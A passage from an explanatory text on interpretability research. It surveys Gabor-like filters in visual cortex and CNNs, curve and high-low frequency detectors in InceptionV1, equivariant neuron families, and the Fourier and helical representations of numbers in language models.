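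The same trade-off holds across an image. Stripes with a wavelength between about 5.6 and 14 pixels produce at least 61% of the example filter's maximum response. Doubling σ₁ to 6 narrows that range to between 6.6 and 10.2 pixels, but the filter then covers twice the distance, so its response locates the stripes less precisely.

In the early 1980s, several researchers proposed that the brain uses filters of this kind in simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that act roughly like the filters of a CNN. Each cell computes a weighted sum of the light in a small region of the visual field, its receptive field, with positive weights in some places and negative ones in others. Kulikowski, Marčelja and Bishop, in *Theory of spatial position and spatial frequency relations in the receptive fields*, reported that Gabor's signals describe simple cells well along one direction, the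 one in which a moving stimulus excites the cell most. Daugman worked out the two-dimensional version and argued that it covers both position and frequency effectively.

*An evaluation of the two-dimensional Gabor filter model of simple receptive fields* (Jones and Palmer, 1987) tested the two-dimensional formula on simple cells in cats. The remaining error looked random, and Jones and Palmer concluded that the formula was a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of the cells.

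Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, repeated this analysis on 70 cells in macaque monkeys. He showed each animal a rapid sequence of striped patterns and reconstructed the receptive field from the patterns that preceded the cell's responses. To compare shapes regardless of size, he divided the width and length of each bell curve by the wavelength, which gives σ₁/λ and σ₂/λ. The example filter has σ₁/λ = 0.375. Cells with many long stripes have high values of both ratios, and cells whose receptive field is a round blob have values near zero. When plotted by these two ratios, the cells lay close to a single curve, so cells with wider bell curves relative to the wavelength also tended to have longer ones.

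### Sparse codes for photographs

Field (1987) objected that a good fit to Gabor functions does not explain why cells should have this shape. He accepted that Gabor functions cover position and frequency well, but pointed out that a code's efficiency depends on the statistics of the images it represents. A Gabor code would be quite inefficient for many kinds of image.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether the statistics of natural scenes would favour such filters. They wrote each image patch I as a sum of basis functions bᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and looked for the functions that minimise this cost (leaving out a scaling constant):

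Σ (I − Σ aᵢbᵢ)² + c · Σ log(1 + aᵢ²)

The first sum runs over pixels and measures how badly the code reproduces the patch. The second runs over activities and is smaller for sparse codes, in which only a few functions have large activities. For example, one activity of 1 and one of 0 add 0.69 to this sum, while two activities of 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, add 0.81. Neither sum specifies waves, bell curves, or what the images show.

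They trained 192 functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the functions were oriented light and dark stripes confined to a small part of the patch. Together they covered a range of positions, orientations and stripe widths. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the data, produced patterns that filled the whole patch.

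Olshausen and Field tested whether their method has a built-in preference for Gabor functions by applying it to artificial images made from a few single pixels, a few patterns of stripes across the whole patch, or a few Gabor functions. The method recovered the ingredients in each case, so the Gabor-like shapes come from the photographs combined with the demand for sparseness.

This explains the form of the filters better than their parameters. Ringach fitted Gabor functions to filters from sparse coding and from independent component analysis, a related method. The formula described both sets approximately, but the filters had more stripes than the monkey cells and included almost no blobs, which are common in monkeys. He thought it too early to reject either theory, because the results also depend on the choice of images and their preprocessing.

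### Fitting a trained filter

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first layer of a CNN they trained to classify small greyscale photographs. The layer had 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. They placed a single 11 by 11 filter in front of this layer, mimicking the cells that process visual signals before they reach V1.

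To fit a filter, a program starts with a guess for the eight parameters and calculates the Gabor function at each of the 49 pixels. It then keeps adjusting the parameters to reduce the sum of the squared differences from the trained weights, until the sum stops falling. The search can get stuck, for example when the function's stripes line up with the wrong stripes in the filter and every small change makes the match worse. *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions* therefore started each fit from 150 random guesses. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* uses a different search method, describes its fitting as "not very reliable", and discards the poor fits.

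Bertoni and colleagues scored each fit by the correlation between the 49 trained weights and the 49 values of the fitted function. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, apart from a difference in overall strength or a constant added to every weight. The mean for the 48 filters that fitted best was 0.926, which corresponds to about 86% of the variance in the weights. This mean excludes the other filters, some of which had more complicated shapes.

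The standard for a good fit also varies between studies. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* counts a unit as well fitted if its correlation with the Gabor function is above 0.4, although a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance. By contrast, *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) shows example filters from a model trained without labels whose differences from the fitted functions are close to zero.

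When a Gabor function fits a filter well, it describes the filter with far fewer numbers. It replaces the 49 weights of a filter in Bertoni and colleagues' network with eight numbers, and the 363 weights of an AlexNet filter with 24, eight for each colour channel.

Alekseev and Bobe trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a first layer that could contain only Gabor functions. Their version of the function has four adjustable parameters: orientation, frequency, phase and a single width. The network's first choice was right for 56.0% of test images, compared with 56.7% for the ordinary network. On the smaller task of telling dogs from cats, the restricted network scored 79.2% after 90 epochs, against 72.6% for the ordinary one. Gabor functions seem to provide nearly everything AlexNet needs from its first layer, although the later layers were trained alongside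 it and may have made up for what was missing.

### Blobs, colours and vision transformers

When Bertoni and colleagues trained the same network without the extra filter in front, the first layer contained both striped filters and round blobs. With the extra filter, the first layer had no blobs. The extra filter had become a round spot with a surround of the opposite sign, and it had a correlation of 0.937 with the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a standard formula for that shape. Whether a first layer contains blobs therefore depends partly on what comes before it.

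A plain blob is technically a Gabor function, because an infinitely long wavelength leaves only the bell curve. Colour is harder to describe because the formula has no parameter for it. Fitting each colour channel separately can describe a patch that is red on one side and green on the other, but it gives three unrelated sets of numbers for what a person would see as one pattern. Pérez and colleagues handle colour in their networks by applying each Gabor filter to every channel and mixing the results with a separate set of weights.

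Colour patches can also replace the stripes almost completely. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), the first-layer filters of CNNs trained on small colour photographs showed patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. The study scored each filter by dividing the highest peak in its spectrum by the spectrum's average. Networks trained by backpropagation, the usual method, scored 1.99 and untrained networks 1.73, a small difference given standard deviations of about 0.5. Bertoni and colleagues had used the same photographs, CIFAR-10, in greyscale, so colour may account for part of the contrast with their results. The extra filter in front of their network may also have contributed.

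Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by a matrix of weights. Each row of this matrix is a filter the size of a patch. In *Quick ViTs* (2025), Nordström and colleagues display the main patterns (principal components) in these filters for two such models, DINOv2 and DeiT III, and find that the patterns look qualitatively different. Each principal component mixes many filters, so it could look unlike a Gabor function even if every filter were one.

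*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies features instead of weights. People labelled about 6,600 features across three models, and those in the early layers included edges, curves and coarse textures, as in CNNs. The early layers also contained features that depend on a patch's position in the image, which the transformers get from the position information added to each patch. The labels are judgements by eye, with no correlation to compare with Bertoni and colleagues' 0.926. They support the view that transformers learn early features similar to those of CNNs, but don't show that the Gabor formula fits those features equally well.

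### What a good fit leaves open

A first-layer filter is easier to interpret than most features because it acts directly on pixels. The neuron's input is a sum of pixel values multiplied by the filter's weights, so a formula that matches the weights describes that input without a probe. For a measured brain cell, the shape of the receptive field may explain only part of the response. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* describes a cat cell whose reconstructed filter matched a Gabor function very well, but the model containing that filter explained only 15.1% of the variance in the cell's responses.

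Even for a CNN, a filter that closely matches a Gabor function may match another formula almost as well. For example, the edge filter described earlier has a wavelength of 8 pixels and σ₁ = 3. A simpler formula, −x′·exp(−x′²/2s²) with s = 1.5 and the same fading along the edge, gives almost the same picture. This formula is the slope of a bell curve. It has no wavelength or phase, and it describes a smoothed measure of how fast the brightness changes rather than a wave that fades out. The correlation between the two is about 0.97, a closer match than the average one between a filter in Bertoni and colleagues' network and its fitted Gabor function. The two formulas differ clearly only for filters with several stripes, because the slope of a bell curve always has exactly two.

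A description has better support when its parameters predict something that wasn't used to fit them. Bertoni and colleagues froze their trained network, then added and trained connections between first-layer neurons. They sorted these connections by the filters' orientations from the Gabor fits. Around a filter oriented at 138 degrees, the strongest connections near the centre went to filters at about the same angle. The preferred angle turned gradually with distance, along paths close to arcs of a circle. The connections therefore depend on orientation, but the slope formula also has an orientation, so this result favours neither it nor the Gabor formula.

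A more direct test would be to replace each trained filter with its fitted function, without retraining, and measure the change in accuracy, as Nanda and colleagues did with the neurons of their modular-addition network. Alekseev and Bobe instead trained a new network around the Gabor filters.

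## Frequency detectors, curve detectors and rotated copies in deeper vision layers

Beyond the first layer, the weights multiply the outputs of other neurons instead of pixels, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons respond to. In 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI and outside collaborators examined InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, neuron by neuron to try to learn what its neurons respond to. The network has about 10,000 neurons, counting each filter as one. Later researchers confirmed some of the team's findings and revised others.

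### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a group of fifteen neurons that the team had not expected to find in the fourth layer, mixed3a. Each responds when an image has high spatial frequency on one side and low on the other. Spatial frequency is the number of stripes or spots in a given distance. It is high for feathers or woven mesh and low for a smooth or blurred surface.

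The team first generated images that strongly activate these neurons. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activation. For all fifteen neurons, the resulting images had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. For one neuron, the team also generated a varied batch of images, all of which kept this contrast in frequency.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the neurons showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as a microphone's grille or a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The neurons sometimes fired where the texture changed but no object ended.

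In photographs, frequency varies together with focus, colour and subject, so the team drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and all fifteen neurons together covered the full circle.

Edges and curves have everyday names, and physiologists had already found cells in animals' brains that respond to them. Words like "blurred", "in focus" and "bokeh", the photographer's term for the look of a blurred background, describe one region at a time. English has no word for a place where fine texture changes to coarse in a particular direction, so the team made up a name from terms used to describe waves.

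### How the network builds them

A high-low frequency detector probably gets its preferred direction from where its weights are placed, rather than from neurons below it that already respond to texture changes in that direction. All the high-low frequency detectors get their strongest weights from the same two groups of neurons in the layer below, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures.

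The team confirmed this by splitting the weights into factors. If W(n, s) is a detector's weight for neuron n at position s, the split has the form

W(n, s) ≈ H(n)·a(s) + L(n)·b(s)

H and L are lists of nonnegative strengths shared by all detectors. The maps a and b can have either sign and differ between detectors. When the team tested H and L on single-frequency patterns, H responded to high frequencies and L to low ones, and the angle of the pattern had little effect on either. In every detector, b was close to the negative of a.

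The whole detector therefore reduces to one map, a, applied to the difference between the H and L responses at each position, which can be called the fineness of the texture. The team noticed that the weights resemble the Sobel filter, a standard formula for finding edges:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Centre | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the fineness is 1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right, multiplying by the weights and adding gives 4 + 4 = 8. An even texture gives 0, because the weights add to zero. With the fine texture on the right, the sum is −8, which ReLU turns into 0. In this idealised form, a high-low frequency detector is an ordinary edge detector that works on fineness instead of brightness.

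One neuron in the layer below already responds to a contrast between textures. The team had expected the detectors to use that directional information, but the neuron contributed as if it simply detected fine texture. The team also did not report how much of the weights the two factors leave unexplained.

In the next layer, the detectors contribute most to neurons that respond to boundaries between objects. Of the 20 neurons with the largest weights from the detectors, eight detect various kinds of boundaries. These eight often respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. A neuron for vertical boundaries, for example, has positive weights from detectors with fine texture on the left and from detectors with fine texture on the right. Such a pair gives an absolute value, like the pairs of ReLU neurons in the pizza algorithm, so it measures the size of the change in fineness regardless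 of its direction. This evidence comes only from the weights, and the team did not remove the detectors to test whether the network then missed boundaries.

### Other networks and the mouse visual cortex

The same team found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The weights behind such neurons again split into a fine and a coarse factor in the three networks where the team tried this (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50). A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of objects also had some possible examples.

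In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern while studying how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a CNN to predict each neuron's responses. They used the CNN to generate the image with the highest predicted response for each neuron, and 20 more images that differed from each other as much as possible but kept at least 85% of that predicted response. When they showed these images to the same mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best one.

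For many neurons, the 20 images shared a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, while the other part looked like different pieces cut from one texture. Images built this way produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images made only of texture pieces. In about three quarters of the neurons, the varying part had the higher spatial frequency.

Ding and colleagues then tested the neurons on boundaries. They took photographs of birds with marked outlines and filled the bird and the background with stripes. For 99.1% of the neurons, the piece of an image predicted to produce the strongest response contained a boundary. The stripes on the two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in direction for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

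These percentages come from the CNN's predictions, since the mice never saw the striped birds. The mouse neurons also require a particular pattern on the coarse side, whereas the detectors in InceptionV1 seem to respond to low frequencies in general. The 2025 preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* suggested in its abstract that universal visual representations govern both brains and artificial networks. The published abstract omits this claim, and in their discussion Ding and colleagues write only that the feature may be common to both.

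### Rotated copies of one feature

High-low frequency detectors are copies of one pattern turned to different angles. Equivariance expresses this as a formula:

f(Rx) = ρ(R)·f(x)

Here x is an image, R is a transformation such as a rotation, and f(x) is the list of neurons' responses. The matrix ρ(R) turns the responses to the original image into the responses to the transformed one. These matrices form a representation of the group of transformations.

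In an idealised case, a layer has eight detectors, 45 degrees apart. Clockwise from the top left, the eight outer numbers in the table of weights above are 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. Moving each number one place clockwise gives the weights of the next detector, which responds most when the fine texture is at the top left.

For an image with fine texture on the left, the responses of the eight detectors are

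8, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6

Turning the image 45 degrees clockwise moves its texture one place round the ring, and the responses become

6, 8, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Rotating the image by 45 degrees moves each detector's response one place along the list, and the last response moves to the front. The matrix ρ(R), an eight-by-eight matrix of zeros and ones, performs this shift, and eight rotations return the list to its original order. The rule holds only for multiples of 45 degrees, because no detector is tuned to an orientation between those of two neighbours.

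Together, these eight numbers represent an angle. If each response is an arrow pointing towards that detector's fine side, the arrows add up to one that points left before the turn and to the top left after it. The ring of weights has a correlation of 0.99 with one cycle of a cosine, so the eight detectors are close to eight phases of a single wave.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such families throughout InceptionV1, although nothing in its design requires rotated copies. The families include rotated curves, lines and edges, circle detectors of many sizes spread over several layers, and neurons that respond to the same pattern in different colours. Some rotated families repeat before a full turn, because a line looks the same after 180 degrees and a hatched texture after 90.

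The colour-contrast neurons combine two transformations, rotation and a change of hue. One neuron might respond to orange on the left and blue on the right. Replacing every hue with its opposite gives blue on the left and orange on the right, which is the same as rotating the pattern by 180 degrees. A family with eight angles and eight hues would therefore have 32 different members, not 64.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, become more common. This is probably because a mirrored photograph of a dog looks as natural as the original, while upside-down dogs are rare. Olah and colleagues also include looser families, such as detectors for long and short snouts. Unlike rotation, lengthening a snout isn't an operation one can repeat and undo, so the formula describes these families only loosely.

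### A shorter description of the weights

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors each read 192 neurons at nine positions, which makes 25,920 weights in total. If the account above were exact, 408 numbers would be enough to specify them: the 384 strengths in H and L, nine numbers for the map, and one angle for each detector.

Connections between two equivariant families become shorter for a different reason. Turning both neurons by the same amount should not change the weight between them:

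W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T is the turn. With eight orientations in each layer, there are 64 pairs of neurons but only eight differences in angle, so eight patterns of weights describe all the connections, as long as each pattern turns with its neurons. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that late curve detectors have positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite one. Among colour neurons, the same hue has a positive weight, a slightly different hue a negative one, and a very different hue a weight near zero. They chose the neurons in both examples because their weights were clean, and say that others may have more complex connections.

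They also warn that families can have gaps, and that a member may be wired slightly differently from the rest, so treating the copies as identical could hide exceptions. Finding the families took a lot of manual searching.

As a check, they trained a network roughly like InceptionV1, forcing half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. If they had understood the families correctly, the same features should appear. The fifth layer, mixed3b, did contain counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries, bumps and parted fur. Because this prediction could have failed, it is better evidence than more well-chosen examples. But they matched the features by eye, and they called the new network's accuracy "abysmal".

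### Curve detectors

The best-studied family consists of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves. The word "curve" describes all ten, so telling them apart also requires the angle of the curve each one responds to. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose this family because researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect anything meaningful, and curves are easy to draw and test.

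The team studied one neuron, number 379, in the most detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. Images that activated it strongly nearly always contained curves at its preferred angle. But strong activations are rare, and the neuron often fired weakly for images where he saw no curve. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its output. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves he had missed, and the team attributes the rest to labelling errors or noise. The label "curve" is therefore well supported for the strong responses but less certain for the weak ones.

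Some artificially drawn curves activated curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average. As a curve's angle changed, each neuron's response rose and fell roughly like a bell curve, but tiny changes to the drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations. A smooth formula with a preferred angle and a width therefore describes the neuron's average behaviour but not its response to every image.

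Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a stronger test. His team wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers by rule, without copying the trained weights, to produce curve detectors. He displayed the handwritten detectors next to the trained ones. The team's explanation was therefore detailed enough to rebuild the feature. To show that it was complete, they would also need to measure the network's accuracy with the handwritten neurons in place.

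### Missing orientations

The ten curve detectors are not evenly spaced. When Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. InceptionV1's "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly explain the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing curve detectors in directions that combine several neurons. She trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers, using up to eight times as many features as neurons. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations not covered by them. At least some of the gaps in the family therefore came from looking only at single neurons.

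The autoencoder split one double curve neuron mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The combined feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose, as expected if the network represents two separate curves that happen to share a neuron.

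Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have tested them systematically. She trained the autoencoder for mixed3b on only one of the layer's parallel branches, which differ in filter size. A later autoencoder trained on all the branches found no feature that lay entirely in that one, and the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there. The curve features were among the most concentrated, so training on one branch affects them less than most, but no single branch shows all of the layer's features in full.

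The autoencoder also does not determine how many curve features there are. Orientation varies continuously, so a larger dictionary might divide it into more features for the same network. It may be more accurate to say that the network represents an angle, and that each neuron or dictionary feature responds to a range of angles.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) builds the symmetry into the dictionary. Its network takes the activations for an image and predicts the activations for that image and every transformed copy of it. The version for mixed3b uses 32 transformations: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. Each feature therefore has 32 directions in activation space, one for each transformation. For a curve feature, these should point in turn to the neurons that respond to the curve as it rotates. This lets a researcher find a family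 without comparing neurons by hand, but only for transformations chosen in advance, so the method would miss a family of hues, for example.

### How much of a layer the surveys describe

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up about 6% of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, and the ten curve detectors make up about 2% of the 480 in mixed3b. The team chose to study both families closely because they were interesting or easy to test. The successful descriptions of these detectors show that such descriptions are possible, but are weak evidence of how many other neurons have one.

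In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. If those layers are the first five, with 1,056 neurons, the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the deeper layers. The estimate relies on the team's own judgement and includes neurons that they described in words, such as dog-head detectors. The share with a short mathematical description must be smaller, and nobody has measured it.

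Measuring it now would be harder, because Gorton's results suggest that neurons are often the wrong units to count. The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so a percentage of features would too. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives more examples of how features are spread over the network, but leaves a full overview to future work, for which it suggests automatic labelling.

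Researchers can avoid hand-picking by averaging all the filters in a layer. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) does this for several image classifiers and a network trained on sound. Beyond the first layer, the average filter is usually highly symmetric about its centre, although a few layers in ResNet-18 are clear exceptions. The average would be symmetric if every pattern in a layer had rotated and mirrored copies in equal numbers, but many unrelated patterns could also average out to a symmetric blob. The result is therefore compatible with widespread families of copies, but it doesn't show how many neurons belong to one.

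## Periods and helices in language models' number representations

Language models develop periodic features for numbers, even though most of their training text has nothing to do with modular addition. A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. Each model in Meta's Llama 3 family has one token, and so one embedding vector, for each whole number from 0 to 999. Researchers can put these 1,000 vectors in numerical order, take the Fourier transform of each coordinate, and add up the power over all coordinates. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that in many transformers the resulting spectrum has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

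These periods suit decimal notation. Odd and even numbers alternate with period 2, and the last digit repeats with period 10. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

The spectra are also very similar across models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4). For number tokens, the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. This was not true of randomly chosen tokens.

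### The generalised helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves with a line. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 in addition problems, and proposed that the residual stream at the token for a number a has the form

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

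B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix C assigns each one a direction in activation space. The four circles share one line, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalised helix. The table shows B(a) for 37 and 47.

| Part of B(a) | 37 | 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 47 |
| Period 2 (cosine, sine) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Period 5 | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Period 10 | −0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 |
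| Period 100 | −0.68, 0.73 | −0.98, 0.19 |

The two numbers end in the same digit, so they share a point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. On a helix with just those periods, only the linear term would separate them. The full formula adds a circle with period 100, on which they are 36 degrees apart. That circle gives each number from 0 to 99 its own point, so the linear term is strictly necessary only for pairs such as 37 and 137, which share a point on all four circles.

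Kantamneni and Tegmark took periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. The spike at period 2 disappeared when they added one more number, which they list as a limitation. With 361 numbers, no wave in the transform has a period of exactly 2. They chose period 100 partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so their formula includes an assumption about what the model ought to represent.

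To fit the formula, they reduced the activations at each layer to 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the matrix C that best fits these components, and converted the result back to the full residual stream. At each layer, 900 fitted coefficients describe 10,000 coordinates, 100 for each of 100 numbers.

They do not report how much of the variance the helix explains. Their main test of the fit was to patch the fitted values into the model, which a later section covers with the other interventions. The other checks are modest. When they refitted a helix with only period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, the ten omitted numbers fell roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. The directions in C were mostly at right angles to each other, except those for the line and the period-100 sine. Those two are hard to tell apart between 0 and 99, where the sine has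 a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself. Kumar and colleagues compared several shapes in the same three models and found better support for a torus or for a helix whose radius changes.

The formula also has a limited range. In GPT-J, the strongest principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different part of the space.

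### A line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argue that models represent a number's value only along a line. They gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were no better, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

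However, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number at any layer. The high correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the dataset has equally many numbers of each length. If the numbers of a given length are spread evenly, a probe that recovered only the length would explain about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions did fall into bands by length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, and in late layers they became noisy again. The results support the view that probes can recover a number's approximate size, but not precisely enough for arithmetic.

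Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a similar conclusion with GPT-J. They fitted a line to its activations for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums up to 100, fewer than 20% of the answers were right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. If the R² refers to numbers read off the line, the typical error is about 1.6 for each number and 2.2 for the sum of two, while an exact answer needs an error below 0.5.

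### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) begins with models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that stored sums on a line should mostly miss by 1 or 2. When Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, although numbers that differ in the hundreds are much further apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar mistakes in GPT-J, where 46% of wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high.

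Levy and Geva then trained probes to place each digit on its own circle. In base 10, a digit t goes to the angle 36t degrees, so 37 has one point at 108 degrees for the tens and another at 252 degrees for the units. They used 1,800 numbers for training and another 200 for testing. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was 20% or less.

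The result for Llama is more surprising because Llama has a single token for 375, whereas Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports that digits form clusters in a circular layout in deeper layers, where linear probes did poorly.

A probe that placed the whole number on one circle of 2,000 points succeeded less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise can make them hard to tell apart, whereas neighbouring digits on a circle of ten are 36 degrees apart. Levy and Geva suggest that models might represent digits separately partly because doing so tolerates more noise.

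The digit circles and the helix are similar. The units circle is the helix's period-10 circle. The tens circle jumps 36 degrees between 39 and 40, while the helix's period-100 circle moves only 3.6 degrees. A probe could still read the tens digit from the period-100 circle by rotating it 16.2 degrees, which puts the numbers 30 to 39 within 16.2 degrees of the point for 3, closer than to the points for 2 and 4. With little noise, Levy and Geva's probes would work on either shape, so their accuracy does not show which one the model uses. Levy and Geva also say that the model may represent the same number in other ways alongside the digits.

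Štefánik and colleagues tested whether many waves together can identify the exact number. For each number from 0 to 999, their probe builds a template from sine waves with learned frequencies, phases and amplitudes, then chooses the number whose template best matches the activation. They took the activations from arithmetic and from sentences about times, measurements, medicine and cooking, and tested the probe on numbers it had not seen in training. Across six models, accuracy was above 90% at most layers and usually lowest at the first and last. A probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the others.

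They also found that, at least in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both. This limits what we can conclude from Zhu and colleagues' probes, which were trained only on addition questions.

### Rules in single neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons that turn two numbers into an answer. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers selected the 200 neurons that most affected the answer in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B, then plotted each neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others are active when a number is even or falls within some range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and the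 right answer gets the highest score because many neurons favour it. The paper calls this a bag of heuristics.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type of rule. The standard was fairly loose, requiring only that the inputs that activated a neuron and those covered by the rule overlap by more than 60%. The researchers also chose the types by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that human categories may have influenced the result.

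Some of these rules may describe neurons that follow waves. After ReLU, a neuron that follows a wave with period 10 is active for numbers ending in a few neighbouring digits, and one with period 100 is active for a range of about 50 consecutive numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons for addition do follow waves, most often with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call this "only a partial view", because many other kinds of rule contribute.

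The disagreement may partly reflect a difference between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues show for Llama 3 8B look unlike those in GPT-J, and think Llama probably uses a modified method. The two accounts also describe different things. A model could represent each number on a helix and still use a large collection of rules to find the answer.

### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable remainder

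In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectra of number representations from every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other designs such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. The same spikes appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. Similar spectra are therefore weak evidence that models have learned the same structure.

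Fu and colleagues then trained several networks of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. For each network, they trained a linear probe to predict n mod T from the embedding of n. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. For remainders modulo 10, a score of 85 means an accuracy of about 87%.

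| Source of the number vectors | n mod 2 | n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a linear recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Token frequencies alone | chance | chance |

All four had clear spikes. Fu and colleagues use "spectral convergence" for the appearance of spikes and "geometric convergence" for the appearance of remainders that a linear probe can separate.

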